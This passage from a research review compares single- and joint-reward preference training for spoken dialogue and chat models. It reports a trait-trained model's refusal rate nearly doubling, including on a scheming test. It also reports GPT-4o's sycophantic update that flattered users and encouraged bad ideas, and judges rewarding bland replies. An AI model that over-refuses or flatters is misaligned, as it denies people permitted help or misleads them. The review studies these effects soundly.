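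This comparison tests the two objectives under the same reward, so it does not show that online training handles conflicting rewards better than DPO on stored pairs. Neither duplex team trained a version with one reward removed, so it is unclear whether, for example, the penalty for continuing to talk makes a system hesitant to start.

Rewarding only timing did not weaken the content of DuplexPO's replies. DuplexPO scored higher than the supervised model without timing data on all eight tests of knowledge, instruction following, speech understanding and reasoning. On one test of general factual questions, its accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 72.0% for the supervised model. Gemini 3.0 Pro compared timestamped transcripts and picked DuplexPO's conversational rhythm as better in 20 of 26 Fisher conversations and in 69% of the Seamless comparisons that were not ties. But Gemini also received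 summary statistics on overlaps and pauses, and no human listeners took part.

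## What single and joint training achieved in one spoken dialogue study

To measure a shortfall from joint training, researchers need a separate model trained on each reward and another trained on several, all from the same starting point. Neither duplex team trained such a set, but Arora and colleagues trained both kinds of model on four rewards. Their joint models kept most or all of the gain in coherence and about three quarters of the gain in voice quality, and they made fewer transcription errors than the single-reward model. Joint training left the model worse on emotion than it was before training.

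### Six runs from one starting model

The model has 1.7 billion parameters and is built on SmolLM2, a small open language model. Its developers trained it further on 213,000 hours of speech and 292 billion text tokens, and it then learned to converse from the Switchboard calls. The resulting supervised model is the baseline. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems*, had shown that a model can learn dialogue from only 300 hours of such calls when it writes its words before speaking.

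Arora and colleagues used DPO to train four single-reward models, one each for coherence, audio quality, intelligibility and emotion. They also trained a three-reward model on the pooled preference pairs for the first three rewards, and a four-reward model that added the emotion pairs. These six models cover fewer than half of the 15 possible combinations of the four rewards. They were tested on Eval2000, a standard collection of English telephone calls.

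The figures below come from the January preprint. Arora and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2026. The published version has the same abstract and is two pages longer.

### How much of each gain the joint models kept

The share of the single-reward gain that a joint model keeps is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{joint} - \text{baseline}}{\text{single} - \text{baseline}}$$

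A share of 100% means no loss, a positive share below 100% means a shortfall, and a negative share means a regression. Lower is better for the last two measures in the table.

| Measure | Baseline | Single reward | Three rewards | Four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (judge's score) | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.29 (shortfall, 73%) | 6.33 (no loss, 100%) |
| Voice quality (UTMOS) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 (shortfall, 77%) | 2.85 (shortfall, 77%) |
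| Word error rate | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.0% (better than single, 182%) | 1.7% (better than single, 157%) |
| Emotion rank | 2.29 | 1.98 | not reported | 3.00 (regression) |

The single-reward column combines four different models, each tested on the quality it was trained for. Testing all seven models on all four measures would give 28 figures, and the paper contains 15 of them. Most of the missing figures concern side effects, such as whether the audio-quality model became flatter or the coherence model harder to understand. The table therefore shows what joint training lost on each quality compared with the best specialist, but not whether any specialist was better overall.

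In the abstract, Arora and colleagues report "consistent gains across semantic quality and audio naturalness". This is correct for both joint models when compared with the baseline. But they also list emotion among the combined rewards without mentioning in the abstract that the emotion result got worse. They report this in the results section and describe it as an inherent trade-off.

### Coherence: the average hides part of the loss

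The four-reward model lost nothing on coherence by the judge's average score, but other measures of the same replies are less favourable. The percentages in brackets are again shares of the coherence-only model's gain.

| Measure | Baseline | Coherence only | Three rewards | Four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies scoring below 5 | 10.2% | 7.1% | 8.5% (55%) | 7.5% (87%) |
| Win rate against the baseline | 50% by definition | 55.4% | 52.6% (48%) | 54.4% (81%) |
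| Repetition (AutoBLEU) | 68.3% | 56.5% | 61.3% (59%) | 59.9% (71%) |
| Perplexity | 21.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 (123%) | 19.9 (100%) |

Both joint models fell short on the first three measures. The repetition figures are useful because they come from counting word sequences, not from a language model's judgment. The joint models had lower perplexity, but bland text also lowers perplexity. Overlap with the human replies (ROUGE-L) fell slightly in all three trained models, from 12.1 to 11.8 or 11.9.

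All of these differences are small, and each comes from a single training run. The two joint runs, which differ only in the emotion pairs, give a rough idea of how much chance might matter. Those pairs don't train the text directly, yet the coherence score rose from 6.29 to 6.33 when Arora and colleagues added them. Arora and colleagues interpret the rise as a benefit of combining preferences. That is possible, since the same parameters produce text and speech, but 0.04 points could easily be variation between runs. The three-reward model's shortfall on coherence is also 0.04 points.

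All three trained models beat the baseline on the judge's score in two significance tests, with p below 0.01. The tests account for chance in the sample of test replies but not in training, and they don't compare single-reward with joint training. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, a share computed from them as 73% could be anywhere from 67% to 80%.

The comparison may also make the joint models look better than they are. The test judge reads transcripts, and the coherence-only model's transcripts probably contain more errors because it had no preference training on speech. The researchers could have removed this advantage by giving the judge the text that each model wrote.

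The shortfall in voice quality is less likely to be due to chance, because both joint models fell short by the same 0.21 points, nearly a quarter of the single-reward gain. It is unclear how listeners would judge the difference, because the audio-quality model had the most opportunity to exploit UTMOS's errors.

### Why the joint models spoke more clearly

The three-reward model made fewer than a third as many transcription errors as the model trained only on intelligibility. An ideal single-reward policy could score lower on the reward it was trained on only if the other policy had a larger KL divergence from the baseline, so the intelligibility run must have stopped short of its optimum or stayed closer to the baseline than the three-reward run did.

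The joint model's lower word error rate may come from longer training, help from the audio-quality pairs, or both. The three-reward pool has 2.4 times as many pairs as the intelligibility set, and a recording with less noise should be easier to transcribe. Measuring the word error rate of the audio-quality model and training the intelligibility model for 2.4 times as long would help separate these effects. If the longer run also reached about 1%, joint training would have no special advantage here.

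The joint models may also have had easier text to speak. The intelligibility-only model learned nothing about word choice, so it presumably still wrote the baseline's repetitive texts, and a speech generator can lose its place in repetitive text. The coherence pairs reduced repetition and may also have encouraged short stock replies, such as "Yeah, I think that's true", which almost any system can pronounce. Having all the models speak the same texts would remove this difference.

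The reported rates describe the best of ten recordings, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Suppose one model speaks a sentence perfectly 20% of the time and another does so 40% of the time, and the ten attempts are independent. The first model fails in 80% of single recordings and the second in 60%, a ratio of 1.3. With ten attempts, the first has no perfect recording for 11% of sentences and the second for 0.6%, a ratio of about 18. Taking the best of ten could have enlarged the ratio between the reported 3.3% and 1.0% in the same way.

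Adding the emotion pairs raised the error rate from 1.0% to 1.7%, which Arora and colleagues call a mild trade-off between expression and intelligibility. One run of each model is weak evidence, but an experiment in emotional speech synthesis found a similar trade-off. In *HPRO* (2026), the system trained without emotion rewards had the lowest word error rate, 3.80%, but little expression. The system trained with all the rewards was the most expressive, with an error rate of 4.02%. Without the content rewards, the error rate rose to 13.61%. Emotion rewards therefore reduced clarity much more when there was no content reward than when there was one.

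### What the emotion ranks can show

The emotion result is the only one in the main table that got worse, and the measure behind it is the weakest of the four. Arora and colleagues ranked five systems on this measure, including a "direct" model that produces speech without first writing text.

| System | Average rank | Average number of systems ahead of it | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-only model | 1.98 | 0.98 | not reported |
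| Baseline | 2.29 | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| Direct model | 2.81 | 1.81 | 2.03 |
| Four-reward model | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.85 |
| Moshi | 4.92 | 3.92 | 3.34 |

The five ranks add up to 15 because the systems are ranked 1 to 5 on every utterance, so one system can move up only if others move down. The four-reward model ranked behind both the baseline and the direct model, which is a bad sign, but the ranks don't show how large the loss is. If the similarities for one utterance were 0.951 for the baseline, 0.950 for the direct model and 0.949 for the four-reward model, the four-reward model would finish two places behind the baseline over a difference nobody could hear.

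Such near-ties may be common. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that even randomly chosen pairs of recordings nearly always scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the same similarity measure. If Arora and colleagues used uncorrected scores, the 2% minimum gap they required for an emotion pair was large relative to that range, which may be why the emotion set is the smallest of the four. The ranking of test replies had no minimum gap.

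Publishing each system's average similarity and spread would show how much emotion the joint model lost on this measure. The share kept, calculated from the ranks as −229%, has no useful meaning.

### Generic words or flat speech?

Arora and colleagues suggest that the coherence reward caused the regression. Language models tend to rate safe, generic replies highly, and such replies give the voice little emotion to express. They cite examples like the bland answer to the caller who had gone into teaching. The judge's prompt partly supports this explanation, since it covers relevance, accuracy, completeness and conversational style, but not whether a reply shows feeling or moves the conversation on.

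The examples are mixed, though. In the teaching conversation, the baseline's answer was longer but hardly more emotional. In another, a user said they had already been somewhere for two weeks. The baseline replied "Oh, okay. I mean, you start it on the fourth day if you want", while the trained model replied "Oh, well, I'm glad you're doing well", which is generic but warmer.

The rewards for audio quality and intelligibility may instead have taught the model to speak flatly. Together, their pairs make up 56% of the four-reward pool, compared with 13% for emotion, and they train the speech tokens directly. The coherence pairs can affect delivery only through word choice or shared parameters.

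Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, saw this kind of flattening in a Korean speech synthesiser for call centres. They trained it using GRPO, with a reward based on transcription errors and the probability a speech recogniser assigned to the text. The character error rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, but the pitch of the voice varied less. They asked 27 people to compare pairs of recordings for natural pitch and rhythm, and converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The synthesiser's rating fell from 1150 to 754, the lowest of any system they rated. By the usual Elo formula, listeners would prefer the original synthesiser about 91% of the time.

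When Shin and colleagues instead ran DPO on 200 human-labelled pairs per round, the rating reached 1190 after two rounds, with an error rate of 3.60%. The drop after GRPO shows that rewarding clarity alone can flatten speech, but it doesn't show that Arora and colleagues' DPO pairs did so, because that GRPO run used 1.6 million prompts and had no competing reward for expression. Ren and colleagues' system also became flat under GRPO when it was trained only for intelligibility, but joint training with a reward for style prevented this. The emotion pairs in the four-reward model should have offered similar protection, but they were few and their labels may have been poor.

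Two more joint runs would separate the explanations, one combining coherence with emotion and the other combining audio quality and intelligibility with emotion. If only the first run fell below the baseline on emotion, the likely cause would be the coherence reward, and if only the second did, it would be the audio rewards. If neither did, the regression either required all four rewards together or was a chance result of one run. To keep total training equal, the researchers would also have to match the number of updates and the share of them that used emotion pairs.

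Two other checks would need no new training. Arora and colleagues could measure emotional similarity in their existing coherence-only, audio-quality and intelligibility models. They could also have the four-reward model speak the texts that the baseline wrote. If its emotion score recovered, that would mean the words had caused the drop, and if the score stayed low, the delivery had.

### The emotion measure may have changed instead

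Both explanations assume that the joint model really expressed less emotion, but the similarity measure gives some reason to doubt this. Tsai and colleagues tested the measure on sets of three recordings: a reference, one with the same emotion and one with a different emotion. The measure passes if it rates the matching emotion closer to the reference, so guessing would succeed half the time. They first corrected the scores for their narrow range. The table gives results for the basic version of the network on two English collections of acted speech.

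| Recordings compared | MSP-Improv | CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 55% | 56% |
| All with the same speaker and words | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong emotion, but the reference's speaker | 38% | 44% |
| Wrong emotion, but the reference's words | 20% | 3% |

The measure did little better than guessing in the neutral comparisons. In CREMA-D, it nearly always picked the wrong recording when the wrong emotion came with the right words. More heavily trained versions of the network were misled less often by the words, but still passed only 50% to 53% of those tests on MSP-Improv. The measure also did not reliably predict which of two synthetic recordings people found closer in emotion to a reference.

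The emotion pairs avoid part of this problem, because both recordings have the same words and should have much the same voice. The test ranking doesn't avoid it, because it compares systems that say different things in different voices. A system could rank higher by sounding like the person on the recording or by repeating some of their words. Moshi speaks in its own assistant voice, which may be a large part of why it came last.

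The four-reward model could have lost places in the emotion ranking in a similar way. The audio-quality reward encourages cleaner speech, while every human reference is a telephone recording, so a cleaner recording might count as a loss of emotion even if the speaker's tone had not changed. Among the systems with a published UTMOS score, the two with the cleanest sound have the worst emotion ranks. However, the direct model has the lowest UTMOS but only the third-best emotion rank, and Tsai and colleagues tested interference from speakers and words, not from telephone lines.

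*Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026) introduces a judge trained on people's judgements of emotional similarity. It agrees with people significantly more often than the embedding measure does, and more often than general audio-language models do. Rescoring the six trained models with a judge like this would be a better test of whether the regression is real than another average rank.

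### The duplex test covers only the text

Arora and colleagues also applied their training to a duplex model. Overlap with the human reply (ROUGE-L) rose from 19.8 to 23.1, perplexity fell from 42.3 to 25.0, and the judge's coherence score rose from 5.95 to 6.00. The results suggest that whole-reply labels can train a model that speaks in blocks. However, coherence rose only a third as much as it did in the turn-by-turn model, and the large fall in perplexity could partly reflect blander, more predictable text.

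The duplex test includes no figures for voice quality, intelligibility, emotion or timing, and does not compare single-reward with joint training. It therefore provides no evidence about trade-offs, even though duplex systems have the most qualities to balance. A model that learned to give longer or more careful replies might also start speaking late or talk over the user, and the text measures would not show this.

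### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to give every model comparable training, which can be measured in more than one way when data is pooled. Matching passes through the data gives the joint model more updates, but matching updates may give it too little training on each reward. Reporting both comparisons, with each model's KL divergence from the baseline, would show whether any shortfall in the joint model depends on the amount of training or persists when the models have moved equally far from the baseline.

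The learning rate also matters. The published settings list one schedule, which gradually reduces the size of the updates over 9,000 steps. If the four-reward run used all 9,000 and the emotion run followed the same schedule for the same number of passes, the emotion run would have ended after about 1,200 steps, with its learning rate still near the maximum. It would therefore have stopped while still making large updates, whereas the four-reward run would have finished with small ones. Fitting the schedule to the length of each run would avoid this.

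Repeated runs would show which differences are larger than chance. If the coherence score varied between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.042, so a shortfall of 0.04 could easily be chance. With five runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.019, and the same shortfall would be about twice the standard error. The larger differences in voice quality might need fewer runs.

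The final scores should also come from judges that were not used in training. Arora and colleagues reused three of the reward measures as tests, and their test judge for coherence had the same prompt as the training judge, a larger model from the same family. Using a different speech recogniser, a second voice-quality predictor and a language model from another family would make inflated scores less likely to carry over to the tests. Testing one random recording per reply, as well as the best of ten, would show how each policy usually performs.

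Human listeners matter most for voice quality and emotion, where the automatic measures are easiest to game. Arora and colleagues collected no human ratings, and they list their reliance on automatic evaluators as a limitation. Human testing is practical for such systems, since Wu and colleagues deployed their preference-trained duplex model and had people evaluate it in conversations longer than a single exchange. To compare single and joint training, listeners could hear the emotion-only and four-reward models answer the same caller, first with identical words and then with each model's own, and say which voice fitted the moment better.

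## Evidence from other conversational systems

Few developers train all the models needed to measure how far a jointly trained model falls short of single-reward models. Some publish single-reward models but no joint one, and others publish a joint model with only a baseline for comparison. One duplex system comes closer, because its developers trained on each kind of preference pair separately and then on all of them.

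### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The best-known conflict between two goals in chat, helpfulness and harmlessness, first appeared in human labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Anthropic published earlier in 2022 than *Constitutional AI*, reported that a preference model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. Refusals probably explain a good part of this. A refusal tends to win a comparison about harm and lose one about help, so a model trained on only one kind of comparison ranks refusals the wrong way round for the other. Preference models trained on a mixture of both learned to favour help on ordinary requests and a polite refusal on harmful ones, so the two goals clashed badly only when one rule had to cover every prompt.

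The assistant in *Constitutional AI*, trained with AI labels for harm, explained its objections to a harmful request instead of dodging it. However, Patel recounts that basic RLAIF, which also relies on AI labels, made replies more harmless but sometimes less correct. *HRLAIF* (2024), which set out to fix this, attributes the problem to AI annotators being unable to check every detail of a reply. If they prefer a fluent solution with an arithmetic error to a clumsy correct one, training rewards the policy for fluency rather than correctness.

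The remedy is a hybrid way of labelling helpfulness, which the researchers had applied only to maths problems and multiple-choice questions. Patel describes it as a mix of AI and human feedback, but the extension *HRLAIF* proposes for code relies on AI. A model would write unit tests to check whether each program works, and preference labels would cover only the explanations around the code. The hybrid version improved both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with basic RLAIF.

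So the lost correctness was a regression, but the comparison was between two labelling methods rather than between training on one reward and training on two. Better labels improved both harmlessness and correctness, so the loss is weak evidence that harmless answers have to be less correct. The researchers expected that a stronger annotator, even GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, would help only partly. ByteDance's customer-service system later took a similar approach, giving checkable facts their own exact reward.

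### Twelve impressions, trained one at a time

In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) trained Japanese chat models on twelve qualities of a whole conversation rather than a single reply, including consistency, personality, empathy, trust and how easy the conversation was to continue. They trained their judge on 1,600 conversations between people and an older dialogue system, each 32 turns long and rated from 0 to 10 on every quality. On held-out conversations, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.18 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5 given only a prompt.

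The researchers took two open chat models of seven billion parameters, CALM2 and Youri, and trained a separate copy of each model on each of twelve impressions with DPO and another with PPO. This produced 48 single-reward models and no jointly trained one. They scored each model only on the impression it was trained for, plus fluency and naturalness, so the study doesn't show how training for empathy affected consistency, or how training for personality affected trust. Scoring every model on all twelve impressions would have given 144 scores for each starting model and training method, and the study has only 12 of them. Adding the rest would have taken little extra work, since one judge already scored all twelve impressions.

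The results show that training on a single reward can fail to improve that reward. Each table cell gives the figures before and after DPO, first for CALM2 and then for Youri. People ranked replies from the untrained, PPO and DPO models from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), with ties allowed, and rated naturalness from 1 to 5.

| Trained on | Judge's score | Rank given by people | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
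| Empathy | 4.77→5.17 / 4.82→5.13 | 2.19→1.44 / 1.97→1.63 | 2.39→3.14 / 1.93→1.97 |
| Trust | 4.29→4.76 / 4.07→4.47 | 2.10→1.56 / 1.90→1.54 | 2.49→3.08 / 2.17→2.46 |
| Personality | 6.00→6.59 / 5.83→6.37 | 2.14→1.36 / 2.01→1.58 | 2.48→2.51 / 2.08→2.09 |
| Consistency | 4.38→4.93 / 4.01→4.46 | 1.91→1.69 / 1.48→1.50 | 2.42→2.60 / 1.91→1.92 |
| Having a topic | 4.92→5.53 / 4.75→5.23 | 1.97→1.86 / 1.77→1.36 | 2.50→2.44 / 2.13→1.77 |
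| Ease of continuing | 6.71→7.24 / 6.60→6.96 | 1.74→2.01 / 1.73→1.90 | 2.48→2.61 / 1.97→1.68 |

DPO raised the judge's score in all 24 cases, by an average of 0.58 points for CALM2 and 0.41 for Youri. People mostly agreed that the targeted impression had improved, especially for empathy and personality. But they ranked both trained models below the untrained ones for ease of continuing the conversation, while the judge scored the trained models higher.

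Naturalness is the closest the study comes to a second quality. It rose in 11 of the 12 DPO versions of CALM2 but in only 6 of the 12 versions of Youri. The largest fall came from training Youri to seem to have a topic it wanted to discuss. This is plausible, because a partner who keeps steering towards their own subject can be tiresome. But one rater judged 100 items for each impression, and average naturalness ratings for the same untrained Youri model ranged from 1.91 to 2.33, so most of the smaller changes deserve little weight.

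PPO did worse: it hardly changed the judge's scores and made Youri less natural in 10 of 12 cases. In the run on ease of continuing, perplexity rose from 22 to 914, which suggests that the model's text had largely broken down.

Yoshida and colleagues also found that their judge gave good scores to dull replies such as "Yes" or "I think it's good", as the coherence judge did in the Switchboard experiments. They suspect that the people who rated the original conversations let general naturalness influence every score. If so, the twelve rewards overlap heavily. Joint training might then appear to harm none of them, yet most of the shared gain could come from bland, inoffensive replies.

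### Content and timing in a duplex system

Wu and colleagues started from Moshi and let many people talk to it about whatever they liked. They transcribed the users' speech and discarded the recordings for privacy. A language model, Mistral Large 2, then scored Moshi's replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, following instructions, tone, talking over the user and failing to answer.

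A low score produced a preference pair. If the content was poor, Mistral Large 2 wrote a better reply. If Moshi had interrupted, the preferred version waited until the user had finished, and if Moshi had stayed silent, the preferred version answered. Language models judge timestamps unreliably, so a program also checked for timing faults. Finally, a speech synthesiser voiced the users' turns and any new replies.

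This produced 154,301 pairs with distinct contexts. About 57% had only a timing fault, 20% only a content fault and 23% both. Among the timing-only pairs, 82% concerned silence and 18% interruptions. The researchers trained Moshi on several subsets, using a version of DPO that divides each reply's log ratio by the reply's length. The last column gives the number of words Moshi says before it has produced 20 padding tokens, which fill its text stream when it has no word to add.

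| Training pairs | Number | Questions answered correctly | Safety | Words before 20 padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Silence only | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| Interruptions and silence | 88,400 | 39.6% | 76.6% | 87.0 |
| All, including pairs with both faults | 154,301 | 39.8% | 77.8% | 81.2 |
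| Final mixture | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

The model trained on all the pairs did slightly better on factual questions and safety than the best model trained on a single kind. Two of the models trained on a single kind scored below the original model on safety. Training on content pairs alone lowered the score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and accepts safe ones, from 61.8% to 55.4%. The resulting model also handled silence from the user less well, and sometimes produced noise.

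Surprisingly, the pairs about silence improved factual accuracy and safety the most. Part of the explanation is that the preferred side of a silence pair is an answer from Mistral Large 2 and the rejected side is no answer, so the pair trains the model on content as well as timing. There were also 2.4 times as many silence pairs as content pairs.

Talking more may itself have raised Moshi's accuracy on questions, because a model that says more is more likely to mention the right answer. A comparison of training methods on the final mixture fits this. With ordinary DPO, Moshi stayed about as talkative as before, at 24.1 words, and its accuracy was 36.2%. The three methods that made it much more talkative, at 42 to 54 words, all reached at least 38%. Ordinary DPO still raised safety to 75.4%, so the safety gain depends less on talking more.

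After training on the silence pairs, Moshi barely paused. Wu and colleagues write that adding interruption pairs moderated this, but the word count fell only from 88.5 to 87.0. Changing the proportions of the pairs had a much larger effect. By the published percentages, the final mixture has about 9,000 pairs that concern only silence, down from 72,000, and about 16,000 that concern only interruptions, nearly all of the original ones. With this mixture, Moshi spoke 51.4 words, still two and a half times the original figure, and kept almost all of its gain on questions and all of its gain on safety. Here too, the size of each dataset acted as a weight, and the default weights, set by how often Moshi failed in each way, were poor.

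Wu and colleagues conclude that a spoken system needs a calibrated mixture of pairs rather than simply more pairs. Their mixture did not transfer well to a version of Moshi with a different voice. Safety rose by 11.0 points and accuracy on questions by 1.0, but the word count rose from 19.3 to 91.3. None of these tests measures how often Moshi interrupts people or how long it takes to answer, which most of the pairs were meant to improve. It is therefore unknown whether pooling reduced the gain on timing.

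In the human evaluation, people in several regions held conversations of 30 seconds to more than two minutes with the original model and with the one trained on the final mixture. Other people then rated transcripts of 99 conversations with each model. In conversations of around 30 seconds, the trained model scored higher on coherence, engagement and relevance. At around 90 and 120 seconds it was still more engaging, but part of that gain came with a loss of coherence and relevance. Wu and colleagues point out that their training pairs mostly concern the first bad reply in a conversation, so the model had learned less about what to do later.

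The evaluation also includes a manual correction, a padding multiplier of 2 that Wu and colleagues applied when they deployed the trained model. They chose this setting by talking to the system, and it was higher for the more talkative voice. The evaluation also captures little of the listeners' experience, because a transcript conveys little about how it feels to be talked over.

### User ratings and flattery in GPT-4o

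OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update that added a new reward to the older ones. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged bad ideas.

In its May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This reward did not come from AI judges. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

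Adding a reward can change which reply wins even if the old reward keeps its weight. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 7 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 8. The honest reply wins on the main reward alone, but if the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the totals are 9.5 and 10, and the flattering reply wins. Williams had found a year earlier that people in a public preference dataset tended to choose the more flattering answer, so it was predictable that the error would favor flattery.

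OpenAI's update made the model worse on a quality that nobody was testing before release. Offline evaluations and trials with small groups of users looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI published no runs that trained on each reward separately, so it is uncertain how much of the regression came from user ratings. Replacing users with an AI judge would not remove the danger, because AI judges can also favour agreeable replies.

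### Fifteen traits at once

OpenAI later reported a case in which many rewards improved together. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training a language model on fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about risks. A language model wrote conversations, each designed to test one trait in one of twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real, and a truthful assistant has to withdraw the claim.

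Each conversation came with written criteria for its own trait, describing what a good reply should do and which faults to avoid. The reward depended on those criteria. The researchers do not name the grader that applied them during training.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and ordinary reinforcement learning tasks made up the rest. The researchers also trained a comparison model on ordinary tasks alone, using the same amount of computing. They then tested seven of the fifteen traits on new conversations, with scores from 0 to 1.

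| Trait | Comparison model | Trained on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.371 | 0.542 |
| Showing assumptions and uncertainty | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Openness to correction and oversight | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| Planning for what could go wrong | 0.372 | 0.576 |
| Protecting the less powerful party | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Resisting rule by status or dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Applying the same standards to everyone | 0.532 | 0.764 |

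All seven tested traits rose. The eight untested traits include several that could plausibly clash with caution or with explaining one's uncertainty, such as giving a lot of practical value in a short answer and taking the initiative on an unclear task. Jagadeesh and colleagues also did not train any model on one trait alone, so it is unclear whether truthfulness, for example, would have risen further on its own.

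The trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered areas including deception, cheating on coding tasks and medical advice. The improvement was significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on 3. Of ten representative evaluations, seven improved significantly under the trait rewards, but none did when training used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. The improvement therefore came from what the reward measured rather than from the extra conversations.

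More frequent refusals were the clearest side effect. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Because a model can look safer by refusing more, the researchers compared the two models only on prompts that both had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. Its lead was 0.20 on openness to correction but only 0.002 on a test of scheming, where refusals rose from 27% to 37%, so much of the improvement on that test may come from declining to answer. The tension between harmlessness and helpfulness persists in a milder form, although the model got no worse on the researchers' tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

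Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the main results with open models and their own synthetic data, since OpenAI had not released its data. They ran 100 steps of GRPO, sampling 16 replies to each of 32 prompts at every step. The results held for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which improved on the traits in fields it had not trained on, did better on alignment benchmarks, and was less affected by prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker for two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

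### Related rewards, shared tokens and room to improve

Whether rewards favour the same replies matters more than how many there are. In OpenAI's experiment, fifteen traits rose together, as far as they were measured, but a single added reward was enough to disrupt GPT-4o's behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations to look for a common factor. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is small but larger than chance would produce. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation.

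Such correlations don't reliably show whether two qualities conflict within a reply. If a company improves most qualities from one release to the next, their scores will be positively correlated, even for qualities that compete within a single reply. Comparing how two rewards rank replies to the same prompt is more direct, though Tsoi and Dönmez found that this can also mislead.

It also matters whether the rewards apply to the same prompts. User ratings and OpenAI's main reward could conflict on the same reply, so the policy had to compromise. The trait conversations each had their own criteria, so a policy could learn to be frank about its uncertainty in one situation and firm about fairness in another. Similarly, the preference models of 2022 learned to favor refusals only on dangerous requests. Separate prompts cannot resolve conflicts within a single answer, such as when a user in a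 hurry asks for medical advice and needs both brevity and caution.

If two rewards concern different tokens, developers can separate them within a reply, as Lin and colleagues did with words and sound. Moshi allows less separation because its text stream contains both words and padding, so a text token helps determine both when Moshi speaks and what it says. As a result, pairs about silence and pairs about content change the same predictions.

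Wu and colleagues left the audio tokens out of the DPO loss. Including them lowered accuracy on questions from 39.2% to about 35%, below the original model's accuracy, and lowered safety from 77.8% to about 70%. The preferred replies had better content or timing, but they did not necessarily sound better than Moshi's own speech.

A model can also improve on several rewards at once more easily if it starts far from the Pareto front. The comparison model in the trait experiment scored between 0.26 and 0.53 out of 1, which left plenty of replies that were better on one trait without being worse on another. A strong model has fewer such replies to find. In GRPO it may also have less to learn from, because all 16 replies in a group more often earn the same score. This could explain the weaker results on newer models, but so could poor synthetic data, and Samyani and Jozdien did not separate the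 two explanations.

Early gains on every trait are therefore weak evidence of what happens near the Pareto front. If the trait training continued until the scores leveled off, and single-trait models were trained for just as long, the results would show whether any trait starts to fall or stops short of the score it reaches alone.
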